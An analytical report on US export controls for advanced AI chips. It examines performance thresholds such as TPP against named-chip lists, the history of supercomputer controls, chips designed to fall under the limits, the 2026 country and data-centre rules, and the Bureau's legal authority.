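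A start-up in Penang, for example, might design a security-camera chip with five billion transistors, which a Taiwanese foundry makes and packages on a 12-nanometre process. Before November 2026, the foundry could attest to the transistor count and ship the chips without a licence. Now the Bureau has to approve the start-up first, because a company based in Malaysia can't become an authorised designer. If the start-up belonged to a German group, it would also lose the transistor-count routes, because the rule applies separately to location and parent company, according to National Law Review. But it might still qualify as authorised through the group's headquarters.

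Without approval, the camera chip is still presumed to be a data-centre accelerator, however slow it is. Another new provision then requires a licence wherever the chip is going. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for designers that are neither approved nor eligible for authorised status.

For these companies, whether a chip counts as an AI chip now depends, in effect, on who designed it. This makes some sense as a response to front companies, since a firm that lies about a chip's performance may lie about other things. It is much harder to defend to the Malaysian government as a control on powerful AI chips, because a Malaysian designer with a harmless product needs US permission, while a competitor in Taiwan can ship a similar one with just an attestation.

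### What TPP leaves out

TPP measures how fast a chip could do arithmetic if it never had to wait for data. In practice, chips spend a lot of time waiting, and large training runs often use less than half of the theoretical peak. How long a chip waits depends on factors that the TPP formula doesn't include.

Total processing performance (TPP) does not measure memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads its own memory. A language model writes its answer one small piece of text (a token) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read almost the whole model from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers it learned in training), stored at 8 bits each, takes up 70 gigabytes. The H100 reads 3,350 gigabytes per second, so it can read the model about 48 times per second, which limits a single user to about 48 tokens per second. The H200 uses the same processor with faster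 memory and reads 4,800 gigabytes per second, enough for about 69 tokens per second. National Law Review's table gives both chips the same TPP.

This can even reverse the ranking. Nvidia's H20, which the company designed to fit under the thresholds, has a TPP of only about 2,400, but it reads 4,000 gigabytes per second and could produce about 57 tokens. By TPP it has 15% of the H100's capacity. For this particular job it is the better chip. (Serving many users at once changes the picture, because the chip can do arithmetic for all of them each time it reads the model.)

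TPP also doesn't measure the links between chips. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 is a rack in which 72 B200 chips exchange data at very high speed. Its TPP is 72 × 36,000 = 2,592,000, the same as the total for 72 unconnected B200s. The unconnected chips would be much worse at training a large model, because the chips in a training run have to share their results constantly.

Software matters too, and is the hardest of these factors to quantify. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of 20,919, about a third more than the H100. A laboratory that wrote its programs for Nvidia chips would have to adapt them to get any of that advantage, and how much it got would depend on the quality of the adapted code.

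TPP is therefore a reasonable guide to how useful a chip is for training, at least among chips with similar memory and links, but a poor guide to how well it runs finished models. Running models matters more as companies put more of their computing into serving users. A government that sets its limit by TPP alone may stop a chip that is mediocre for running models and let a better one through.

Companies that apply under the Bureau's January 2026 policy to sell chips to China must report memory bandwidth, link bandwidth, memory capacity and peak power as well as TPP, according to *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*. An independent American laboratory must confirm the chip's technical capabilities before export.

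## Do performance thresholds last, and is naming chips better?

Governments have seldom kept a performance threshold for computers unchanged for more than three or four years. In the 1990s ordinary computers kept getting fast enough to exceed the limits, and since 2022 Nvidia has designed chips that fall just below the current ones. A list of model names would have missed those chips too. Names are still useful, though, and US officials rely on them more than the control list suggests.

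### Supercomputers, 1992 to 2006

From the early 1990s until 2006 the United States controlled powerful computers by their composite theoretical performance, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, trace the changes for the US Congress. A company that wanted to sell a computer to a country such as China or Russia needed a licence above these levels:

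| Year announced | Licence needed above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1995 | 7,000 for civilian users, 2,000 for military users |
| 1999 | 12,300 for civilian users, 6,500 for military users |
| 2000 | 28,000 for all users |
| 2001 | 85,000 |
| 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, doubling about once a year. Faster ordinary computers explain much of the rise. New desktops in 2004 scored 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so under the 1995 limits the faster ones would have needed a licence for any buyer in China.

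In the Federal Register's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000), officials called 28,000 "a realistic and enforceable control level" because computers of that power were so widely on sale. The 2002 limit reportedly followed the arrival of Intel's Itanium processor. A popular server with 32 Itaniums scored 190,000, exactly the new limit.

The government took much of its method from *Building on the Basics*, a Stanford University study for the Commerce and Defense Departments. In it, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) argued that a threshold makes sense only if some important military problems require powerful computers, some countries of concern have the skill to work on those problems, and the computers have features that make control possible.

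They turned this into a test with two bounds. The lower bound is the level of performance that a government can't realistically stop from spreading. The upper bound is the performance needed by the least demanding military application above that level. A sensible threshold lies between the two, but if no important application remains above the lower bound, there is no sensible threshold.

In mid-1995 Goodman and colleagues put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. They expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. One group of military research applications started at about 7,000, and another group, of military operations such as battlefield weather forecasting, started at about 10,000. By their forecast, uncontrollable machines would pass both starting points within five years. They recommended repeating the calculation at least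 every twelve months.

Whether a computer was controllable depended on its power, its size, the price of the basic model, how easily a buyer could upgrade it, how many units the maker sold, and whether it went through resellers. The study assumed that control became impractical about two years after a product went on sale, partly because makers lost track of old machines when customers replaced them.

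Congress's audit office, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), complained in *Export Controls* (1998) that the study had no empirical evidence for its claim that these computers were uncontrollable. The study's thresholds were also vague. For example, the number of units that would be difficult to track could be anything from 200 to several thousand. Officials couldn't explain why they had set the military limit at 2,000 MTOPS when, according to their own study, anything below 4,000 was uncontrollable. The higher limits did reduce paperwork, since computer export licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997.

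The GAO was right about the evidence, but the six factors are still a useful checklist, and AI chips get a mixed result on it. Very few companies can make the best chips, and a cluster is expensive and hard to hide. But Nvidia sells its chips in large numbers through many server makers, and a single accelerator card fits in a suitcase. Goodman, Wolcott and Patrick Homer returned to the question in 1998, in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, and found computer controls "still viable, although much weaker than in the past".

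In 2006 the government replaced the measure itself. The old formula rated clusters of cheap processors about as highly as vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, although American officials considered the vector machines much more important for military work. The new formula, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), counts only arithmetic on 64-bit numbers and multiplies the speed by 0.9 for vector processors and by 0.3 for others. With a limit of 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second, a vector machine needed a licence above about 0.83 trillion actual operations per second (0.75 / 0.9), and an ordinary cluster above 2.5 trillion (0.75 / 0.3).

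The Bureau left out arithmetic on short numbers because by then even cheap processors could do it, for video and sound. Neural networks depend on that arithmetic, so the 2006 formula is a poor guide to AI chips, and total processing performance (TPP) counts short numbers again. The Bureau also rejected suggestions to include memory speed and the speed of links between processors, because they were hard to define or required more confidential data from manufacturers. The 2022 chip rule used link speed, and the January 2026 rule uses memory speed.

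Changing a limit also took time. A law of November 1997 required the President to justify each increase to Congress, and at first one of the limits could rise only 180 days after the report. If computers double in speed every year, they get about 40% faster in that time. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) concludes that one of these reports, on the new formula, did not fully cover foreign availability, military uses and the effect on US security, all of which the law required.

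### Chips built to fit the limit

In the 1990s, the main problem with performance thresholds was that computers across the whole market got faster and outgrew them. With the October 2022 rule on AI chips, the problem was instead that a single company could redesign its products around the rule within weeks.

The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it reached both the equivalent of a TPP of 4,800 and a speed of 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) for moving data to and from other chips. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, has a TPP of 4,992 and links of exactly 600 GB/s, so it just reached both limits, and the rule covered it. In November 2022 Nvidia announced the A800, which did arithmetic at the same speed but had links of 400 GB/s. Nvidia changed the H100 in a similar way to make the H800.

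| Chip | TPP | Links (GB/s) | October 2022 thresholds | October 2023 thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Over | Over |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Under | Over |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | Over | Over |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | Under | Over |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Under | Under |

Slower links make it harder to train a large model across many chips, but engineers can work around much of the problem. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. Its software kept the chips calculating while data travelled between them.

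When the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced link speed with performance density in October 2023, the A800 and H800 went over the threshold. Nvidia responded with the H20, which performs 148 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368, which is 1.3% below the limit of 2,400. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more also needs a licence if its density reaches 3.2. The H20 uses the same 814 mm² die as the H100 with most of the arithmetic capacity disabled, so its density is 2,368 / 814, or about 2.9.

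The density test catches a maker who splits a powerful chip into several small ones, but it does little against a large die that the maker has deliberately slowed down. Nvidia left the H20's links at full speed and gave it faster memory than the H100's, which is why it runs trained models so well.

Under the 2023 rule, exporters had to notify the government about certain chips just below the main threshold, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Nvidia designed the H20 to fall below this buffer zone too.

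On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to send the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two. The published thresholds did not change. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold chips and supply commitments. The government reversed its decision in July and began issuing licences for the H20 in August.

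### A limit drawn around two products

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security set two more limits to determine which chips get more lenient treatment. An application to export chips from the United States to China gets a case-by-case review if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. Chips above either limit still face a presumption of denial. The rule gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that qualify.

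| Chip | TPP | Share of the 21,000 limit | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Share of the 6,500 limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 75% | 4,800 | 74% |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 99.6% | 6,000 | 92% |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | 171% | about 8,000 | 123% |

The MI325X qualifies by 81 points of TPP. It is hard to think of a military reason for allowing 20,919 but not 21,000. Officials probably knew which products they wanted to allow and set the limit by rounding up from the faster one. Any TPP limit between 21,000 and 36,000 would have sorted these three chips the same way. The Bureau chose the bottom of that range, which left chipmakers almost no room to build a chip faster than the MI325X that still qualifies.

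The rule counts any connection between the processor and its memory as either memory bandwidth or link bandwidth, so a maker can't leave fast memory out of both figures by putting it behind a link. But the rule only requires companies to report link bandwidth and doesn't limit it.

Nvidia could still try to build a new chip for these limits. Half of a B200, for instance, would have a TPP of about 18,000 and a bandwidth of about 4,000 GB/s, which is below both. The rule's summary excludes such a chip by admitting only those already on sale in the United States when the Bureau published the rule. The amended regulation doesn't include that date, but it partly achieves the same result by limiting exports of a product to China to half of the computing power that the maker has shipped to American customers in the same product. If Nvidia has sold 200,000 of a chip at home, it can apply to send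 100,000 to China. A chip made only for China, as the H20 was, can't use this route because it has no American sales.

These conditions come close to naming the chips. Together, the numbers and the date describe a small set of existing products that anyone could list, even though the numbers look like a general standard.

Eligibility also depends on where the chip is shipped from. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that re-exports to China, and transfers within it, still face a presumption of denial. An H200 shipped to China from California can therefore qualify, while the same chip re-exported from Malaysia can't.

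President Trump imposed a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips at the same time. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) describes the tariff as covering chips with the same performance thresholds. The tariff's actual figures are narrower, because they have lower limits as well as upper ones. It applies in two bands:

- a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500, with memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 GB/s;
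- a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100, with memory bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 GB/s.

The H200 falls in the first band and the MI325X in the second. The H100, whose memory bandwidth is only 3,350 GB/s, falls in neither, although its figures are low enough for the export policy. The tariff matters for sales to China because the chips are made in Taiwan and must first enter the United States, where a laboratory has to test a sample of each shipment.

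A band as narrow as the second one works like naming a chip and has the same weakness. If AMD slowed the MI325X by 0.6%, its TPP would fall to about 20,790. On the numbers alone, the chip would then avoid the tariff and still qualify for an export licence. AMD would have to explain the change to the Bureau, since applicants must account for any difference from the specifications at launch, but customers would barely notice it.

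The sales so far are weak evidence of whether the limits are in the right place. According to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H100 and H200 generation in one quarter, about 2% of its revenue. It then stopped shipping them, and announced this in November 2026 without giving a reason. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter mainland China.

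Those two figures are hard to reconcile. At an assumed price of $25,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy 96,000 chips, so Nvidia booked most of the 600,000 in other quarters, never booked them, or the estimate is too high. Beijing was holding back imports to encourage Chinese chip makers. Sales depended on decisions in Beijing and at Nvidia as well as on the American limits.

### Where officials use names

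The US government first restricted Nvidia's AI chips by name. On 26 August 2022, six weeks before the first public rule, it told Nvidia that exports of the A100 and H100 to China and Russia needed a licence. The requirement also covered any future Nvidia chip roughly equal to the A100 in both peak performance and link speed. AMD received a similar notice that affected its MI250.

Exporters call these notices "is informed" letters because the regulations allow the Bureau to impose a licence requirement by informing a company of it. Most of these letters have combined chip names with performance figures, as the H20 letter did. Officials name a chip to show the company what worries them, and covering chips with comparable performance makes it harder to sell nearly the same product under another name.

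The Bureau can impose controls faster by letter than by rule. In October 2023 the new thresholds were due to take effect after 30 days, but a letter applied them to Nvidia's data-centre chips within a week of the announcement. The Bureau keeps this power under the November 2026 rule. National Law Review reports that it can tell a company that specified items present an unacceptable risk of use in, or diversion to, a data centre that the rule restricts.

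The disadvantage is that a letter binds only the company that receives it, and the government doesn't have to publish it. The public knows about Nvidia's letters because Nvidia had to disclose them to its shareholders. A private firm could keep its letter secret. A reseller in Singapore might not know that a requirement exists, and a customs officer in Port Klang has no list to check. A competitor could also keep selling an equivalent chip until it received its own letter.

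The most public use of names came in May 2025, when the Bureau issued guidance on Huawei's Ascend accelerators that named the 910B, 910C and 910D. The Bureau reasoned that Chinese chips meeting the thresholds of entry 3A090 were probably made with American technology and in violation of US rules, so anyone who buys or uses them without permission also risks breaking US law.

Naming the chips helped because Huawei publishes much less about its chips than Nvidia does. A buyer who wants the TPP of an Ascend 910C has to rely mainly on outside estimates. The guidance also named the 910D before Huawei had put it on sale, so a list can sometimes include a chip before its release.

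The guidance was less clear for buyers outside China. The Bureau first announced that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" was a violation, but soon replaced this with a warning about the risk. Later that month a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project that would use Ascend chips, and her office withdrew the remarks within days. It was clear which chips the guidance covered, but people still disagreed about whether the United States had any authority over them.

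### The case for a list of names

The best argument for naming chips is that it gives exporters certainty. An exporter who finds "H100" on a list doesn't need a formula, so there is no risk of a twofold error from using the wrong figure in a brochure.

The objection to listing chips by name is that the maker chooses the name. Nvidia announced the A800 a month after the October 2022 rule, and a list containing only "A100" and "H100" would have missed it. A government could list the die instead. The H100, H800, H200 and H20 all use a die that Nvidia calls GH100, so one entry would have covered all four. But the L4 shares its die with the RTX 4070 gaming card, so listing that die would cover both. To cover only the L4, the list would again need product names or performance figures.

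Even an officer with no technical training can quickly check a chip's name against a list, but this only works for chips already on it. Adding a new chip can take a long time. Nearly a year passed between the announcement of the A800 and the rule that covered it, and the H20 was on sale for about a year before the April 2025 letter. International lists take longer still. The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed in December 2002 to raise their shared supercomputer limit, and the United States put the change into its rules in December 2003, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003).

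A third argument is that a list gives engineers no number to aim at. Nvidia could design the H20 with a TPP of 2,368 because it knew the limit was 2,400. But under a list, a maker doesn't need to slow its next chip down. A new accelerator twice as fast as the H100 could ship until officials listed it, whereas a threshold would cover it from the first day. The H20 was a nuisance for the US government, but the thresholds had at least forced Nvidia to make it 85% slower than the H100 at arithmetic.

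The gap is wider for makers that officials don't know. Nvidia announces its products at conferences and discusses them with Washington. A small design firm that orders chips from a foundry may do neither, and its product could reach customers before officials have heard of it. Unlike a list, the American presumption that advanced chips from unapproved designers are data-centre chips deals with this problem by controlling a chip until somebody shows that it shouldn't be controlled.

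Restricting chips by name or by individual performance does little to stop buyers from combining many weaker ones. A cluster of 1,000 H100s has a total TPP of 15,824,000, which a buyer could match with 6,683 H20s. The H20s would use about 2.7 megawatts at full power, compared with 0.7 for the H100s, and would need many more connections. This would be expensive and awkward, but possible for a large company. The GAO described the same method in 1998, when buyers could link personal computers to get the power of a controlled machine.

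The November 2026 rule partly addresses this by limiting a data centre's total TPP. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP (equivalent to about 758 H100s) to a company headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. But the requirement applies to chips under 3A090 and related entries, so it appears not to cover a supplier whose chips are all below the thresholds.

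On this record, names are worse than numbers at deciding what a government controls. They are better at telling people what it has decided.

### Thresholds with a named annex and a review date

A control list could use both performance thresholds and named chips. In a simple version, any chip that reached the thresholds would need a licence, whether or not it was listed. A public annex would name the models that officials had already classified, along with any chips below the thresholds that they had decided to control. Officials would have to review the thresholds on a fixed schedule, perhaps every twelve months, as Goodman and colleagues recommended.

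| Case | Thresholds only | Names only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip built to fit a limit (A800, H20) | Missed until the limit changes | Missed until listed | Missed until listed or until the limit changes |
| Fast chip from an unknown designer | Covered at once | Missed until listed | Covered at once |
| Chip with few published figures (Ascend 910C) | Covered, but hard to confirm | Clear once listed | Covered, and clear once listed |
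| Thousands of chips below the limit | Missed | Missed | Missed unless there is also a limit on the total |

The hybrid is at least as good as either method in every row, but it might not have changed much for the A800. Nvidia had announced the chip publicly, and officials could already have sent a letter about it, but they took almost a year to act. In 2025, the government allowed H20 sales, stopped them and allowed them again within about four months, while the chip stayed the same. An annex can make a decision take effect sooner, but it doesn't help while officials are undecided.

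The annex would still be clearly better than letters, because every exporter could read it, competing companies would face the same rule on the same day, and a foreign customs office could compare it with an invoice.

The review date is harder to design. Goodman and colleagues observed that the government tended to put off reviews until industry applied a lot of pressure. A deadline only helps if something happens when officials miss it. If the thresholds expire at that point, a late report could end controls on every chip on the market, but if they stay in force, officials lose nothing by being late.

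A third possibility is for the limit to rise automatically unless officials decide otherwise. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) called fixed supercomputer thresholds obsolete and favoured some form of indexing. For AI chips, a TPP limit of 4,800 that doubled every two years from October 2022 would have reached 19,200 by October 2026, and neither the H100 nor the H200 would need a licence.

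Whether that is a fault depends on the limit's purpose. The supercomputer limits of the 1990s followed what anyone could buy, on the theory that controlling common goods is pointless. But if the purpose is to restrict what a buyer can do with a chip, the arrival of faster chips is no reason to loosen the limit, because an H100 can still train the same models as before. US policy has moved some way towards the first view. The January 2026 limit for case-by-case review is 4.4 times the original threshold of 4,800, set 39 months earlier, which is a doubling about every 18 months, although every sale still needs a licence. An annual review would at least require officials to say which view they hold.

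The text would also have to state that a chip not listed in the annex may still need a licence. Otherwise traders would treat the annex as complete, and the hybrid would in practice become a list of named chips.

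## When is a shipment to a third country controlled?

A chip that meets the thresholds of entry 3A090 needs a US licence only if US rules apply to that particular chip and the country, customer or use is restricted. Until November 2026, a seller could ship an H100 to a Malaysian company in Malaysia without a licence, but not to a Chinese company there. Both sales now need a licence.

### How American rules follow a chip abroad

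Factories in Taiwan make many of Nvidia's chips, and a server assembled there can go straight to Malaysia without entering the United States. That trip counts as a re-export, but American re-export rules apply only to goods that American law already covers.

The foreign direct product rule extends that law to goods made abroad. A foreign-made chip is subject to US rules if the chip, the factory that made it, or one of the factory's major machines is the direct product of certain American technology or software. Almost every advanced chip meets this condition.

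A separate condition concerns the destination. In October 2022, the version for AI chips covered only those bound for China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added more countries in October 2023, and its *AI Diffusion Rule* of January 2025 extended the condition to chips "destined to any location worldwide". BIS cancelled most of that rule in November 2026 but kept the worldwide scope. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that the worldwide scope keeps chips under US authority after foreign companies build them into their own products.

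A chip can be subject to US rules without needing a licence. If a seller sends an H100 from Taiwan to a German company in Germany, for example, the chip is subject to US rules but usually needs no licence. The rules' worldwide scope matters because the Bureau can later require a licence for a new country or kind of use, and the chip will already be under its authority.

For most destinations, a foreign product is normally exempt if controlled American parts make up no more than 25% of its value. For example, $60,000 of American chips make up 3% of the value of a $2 million medical scanner. The November 2026 rule removes this exemption for AI chips if someone in the supply chain knows that the product will serve a restricted use in a data centre.

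### Country groups and headquarters

The Bureau sorts countries into groups, and one country can be in several. Group A consists mostly of allies and members of export control regimes. Group D consists of countries of concern, with a numbered column for each reason, including D:1 for national security, D:4 for missiles and D:5 for a US arms embargo. D:5 has 22 members. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists not only China, Iran and North Korea among them, but also Cambodia, Haiti and Nicaragua.

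In October 2023, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the licence requirement beyond China to all countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except those also in A:5 or A:6, two groups of closer partners. Saudi Arabia is in D:4, so chips shipped there need a licence. Israel is also in D:4 but is exempt because it is in A:6. Mondaq puts the number of countries at 43 and explains that BIS wanted to stop China from evading the controls through transshipment points.

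Malaysia was in none of these columns, so a longer list of countries did not cover a Chinese company that opened a data centre there. The 2023 rule added a headquarters test. A seller needs a licence if the chips are "for an entity" that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives the example of a Chinese cloud provider operating in some other country. The test also covers a Shanghai company's subsidiary in Malaysia, wherever the subsidiary is registered.

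Exporters had some reason to doubt in 2025 that the headquarters test still applied, because the Bureau had announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which rewrote the licence requirements for the same chips. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026) describes how the Bureau removed that doubt in guidance issued on 31 May 2026. BIS (2026) reasoned that the test was older than the Diffusion Rule, so the decision not to enforce the rule had never suspended the test.

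The position since 19 November 2026 is as follows.

| Destination | Licence needed for a 3A090 chip? | How the Bureau reviews applications |
|---|---|---|
| Macau and Group D:5, including China | Yes | Presumption of denial; case by case for some less powerful chips going to China or Macau |
| Groups D:1 and D:4, unless also in D:5, A:5 or A:6 | Yes | Presumption of approval |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Yes, unless the recipient is a US-headquartered company | Case by case |
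| United Arab Emirates | Yes, unless the recipient is on an approved list | Presumption of approval |
| Other countries | Only if the customer or the data centre's use is restricted | Depends on the restriction |

A Saudi company starts with a presumption of approval, even though the Bureau lists Saudi Arabia for missile concerns, while a Malaysian company gets a case-by-case review. In that review, the Bureau considers US national security, the effectiveness of Malaysia's export controls, and how well Malaysia cooperates with it on enforcement, according to National Law Review (2026).

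### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau tried to cover the whole world with a single system of chip controls, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Close allies could buy chips almost freely, arms-embargoed countries could buy none, and dozens of countries in between, including India, Israel, Poland and the Emirates, had national caps. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compares this system to the Allies' rationing in the First World War. The framework also controlled the model weights (the numbers an AI model has learned) of some advanced models.

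A middle country's cap was 790 million TPP through the end of 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Each customer could also buy up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence and without counting towards the cap. A company that passed a government security review could exceed its country's cap, and Hughes Hubbard & Reed put the gain at more than six times what the entire country could otherwise import.

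The chip industry and several American partners protested against the rule. In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. The Bureau did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026. In the meantime, the 2023 country list and the headquarters test stayed in force, and a Malaysian company could buy H100s without a licence.

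By July 2025, officials had a narrower replacement in mind. That month, The Decoder's *US government plans new AI chip export controls targeting Malaysia and Thailand* relayed news of a draft about suspected smuggling through Malaysia and Thailand. The final list, 16 months later, had five countries. The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) notes that one earlier press account had also included Norway and South Africa.

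### Licences for five countries, and a separate deal for the Emirates

The Bureau of Industry and Security now requires a licence to send controlled chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within one of these countries. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser.

The exemption for American companies depends on who receives the chips. Suppose Microsoft and a Malaysian company each order 1,000 H100s for neighbouring sites in Johor. The seller needs a licence for the Malaysian company's order, but only has to report Microsoft's by the first business day of the next month. The report must give the companies involved and their ultimate parents, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. These reports will give the Bureau a running record of American companies'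 chips in the five countries, but it will not automatically have one for anyone else's chips.

Shipments that were already on their way on 19 November could continue under the old rules if they arrived within 30 days.

In July 2026, the Bureau moved the United Arab Emirates from D:4 to A:5, a group whose members normally need no licence for AI chips, but it still requires a licence unless the recipient is approved. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) lists the approved recipients as Emirati government agencies, eight American companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI, and, for 270 days, the Emirati AI companies G42 and Core42. After that, G42 and Core42 must either become "U.S. companies" or apply for approval.

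The Bureau justified this treatment by citing the Emirates' commitment to preventing diversion, but also their help against Iran and more than $1 trillion of investment in the United States, according to The Straits Times' *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips*. The newspaper adds that the Emirates are the only country in A:5 that belongs to none of the multilateral export control regimes. Malaysia is outside those regimes too, so something else must explain its different treatment, and relations with Washington are an obvious candidate.

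### Data centres anywhere in the world

The most original part of the November rule applies in every foreign country, including allied ones. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that gives, or will give, companies from Macau or Group D:5 access to more than 12 million TPP in total (about 758 H100s).

The limit applies to the computing power that restricted customers can use, regardless of the data centre's size. Suppose a data centre in Johor has 10,000 H100s and rents 400 to one Chinese company and 400 to another. Together the two companies have access to about 12.7 million TPP, which is over the limit, but each alone has 6.3 million, which is under it. WilmerHale reads the rule as counting the restricted companies together. National Law Review describes the limit as applying to access for "a company". The Bureau's own preamble uses both the singular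 and the plural, which leaves the question unsettled for operators with many small Chinese tenants.

Data centres that share work over a network as a single system count as one data centre. The supplier also has to consider what the tenants do for others. If a Singaporean start-up rents 1,000 H100s to train a model for a bank in Shenzhen, the chips count as computing power for the bank.

The 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used to train V3 have about 32 million TPP together, or 2.7 times the limit. But the limit applies to computing power at any one time, and the rule doesn't limit how long a customer may use it. DeepSeek reported that the training took 2.79 million chip-hours. On 758 chips of similar speed, the same work would take about five months. The rule would therefore slow a training run of that size but not prevent it. A run a hundred times larger would take more than 40 years on the same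 chips.

A Chinese customer can also trigger the older headquarters test. The Bureau now reads "for an entity" to include chips for a data centre where one restricted company rents more than half of the computing power. A data centre can trigger this test even if it is far below 12,000,000 TPP.

| H100s in the data centre | Rented to one Chinese company | TPP rented | Over 12,000,000? | Over half? |
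|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 150 | 2.4 million | No | Yes |
| 10,000 | 500 | 7.9 million | No | No |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 15.8 million | Yes | No |

On the Bureau's reading, a supplier that knows about these arrangements needs a licence in the first and third cases. It needs one in the second case only if the data centre is in a country where chips need a licence anyway.

The rule exempts computing power that a data centre provides only for commercial recommender systems. A Chinese online shop could use any number of rented H100s to decide which shoes to show a customer. If it also used the chips to write the shoe descriptions, it would lose the exemption, because the definition that WilmerHale quotes excludes systems that generate new content. The supplier must also report the arrangement to the Bureau.

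### What suppliers and operators have to do

Most suppliers don't know who rents computing power from their customers, but under the rule they are expected to find out. According to National Law Review, a supplier has to obtain the data centre's own checks on its tenants, including whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the Bureau presumes that the supplier knows of a restricted use until the supplier resolves the doubt. The Malaysian colocation operators who don't know who ultimately uses their machines will have difficulty providing this information.

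The duty to get a licence continues after the sale. If an operator in Johor buys chips for Malaysian customers and a year later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese company, the operator needs a licence, even if it had no part in importing them. American operators need one too, because the exemption for US-headquartered companies applies only to the five-country requirement.

Data centres that were already providing "significant" computing power to restricted companies have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Otherwise they face "future export restrictions". The rule doesn't define "significant" for this purpose, though lawyers at A&O Shearman think it reasonable to expect the word to include anything above 12,000,000 TPP. Because operators must obtain the licence by the deadline, the Bureau also has to make its decision by then.

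The rule has a large gap, because it restricts exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, and National Law Review concludes that its text therefore doesn't cover data centres inside the United States. Under this rule, a Chinese company that can't rent 1,000 H100s in Johor, Malaysia, could rent them in Ohio. There may be good reasons for the difference, since American authorities can inspect a building in Ohio and seize its contents, but those reasons are unlikely to persuade a Malaysian operator that loses the customer.

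### Does the Bureau have the authority to do this?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Bureau power over exports, re-exports and in-country transfers of goods, software and technology. Renting out a computer is a service, and the Bureau previously advised that selling computing capacity fell outside its rules. WilmerHale says the Bureau had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have extended the law to cloud services. Congress hasn't passed it. The Bureau's support for the bill is evidence against the claim that it already had this power.

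The new rule partly avoids the problem by attaching the requirement to the chips. If a supplier ships H100s to a data centre and knows that a Chinese company will rent most of them, it is exporting goods with a known use. This part of the rule looks fairly secure, because the Bureau has controlled exports by end use for decades, for example where the goods might help a missile programme.

The Bureau's case for control is weaker when an operator buys the chips lawfully and later takes on a Chinese tenant, because the chips don't move or change owners. The Bureau treats the change of use as an in-country transfer. Its regulations offer some support for this, since they already defined such a transfer as a change in end use or end user within a foreign country. But on that reading, the owner of an American chip could need permission for a new use at any time in the chip's life, which is a broad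 power to derive from a law about exports.

The Bureau's least convincing claim is that the headquarters test has covered majority tenants since 2023. According to Holland & Knight, the Bureau advises companies that broke the test to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls the Bureau's assertions about earlier data-centre arrangements "significant but contestable", and the 2023 text didn't expressly mention rented computing power. A company that relied on the Bureau's own advice now has to decide whether to report something it had good reason to think was legal.

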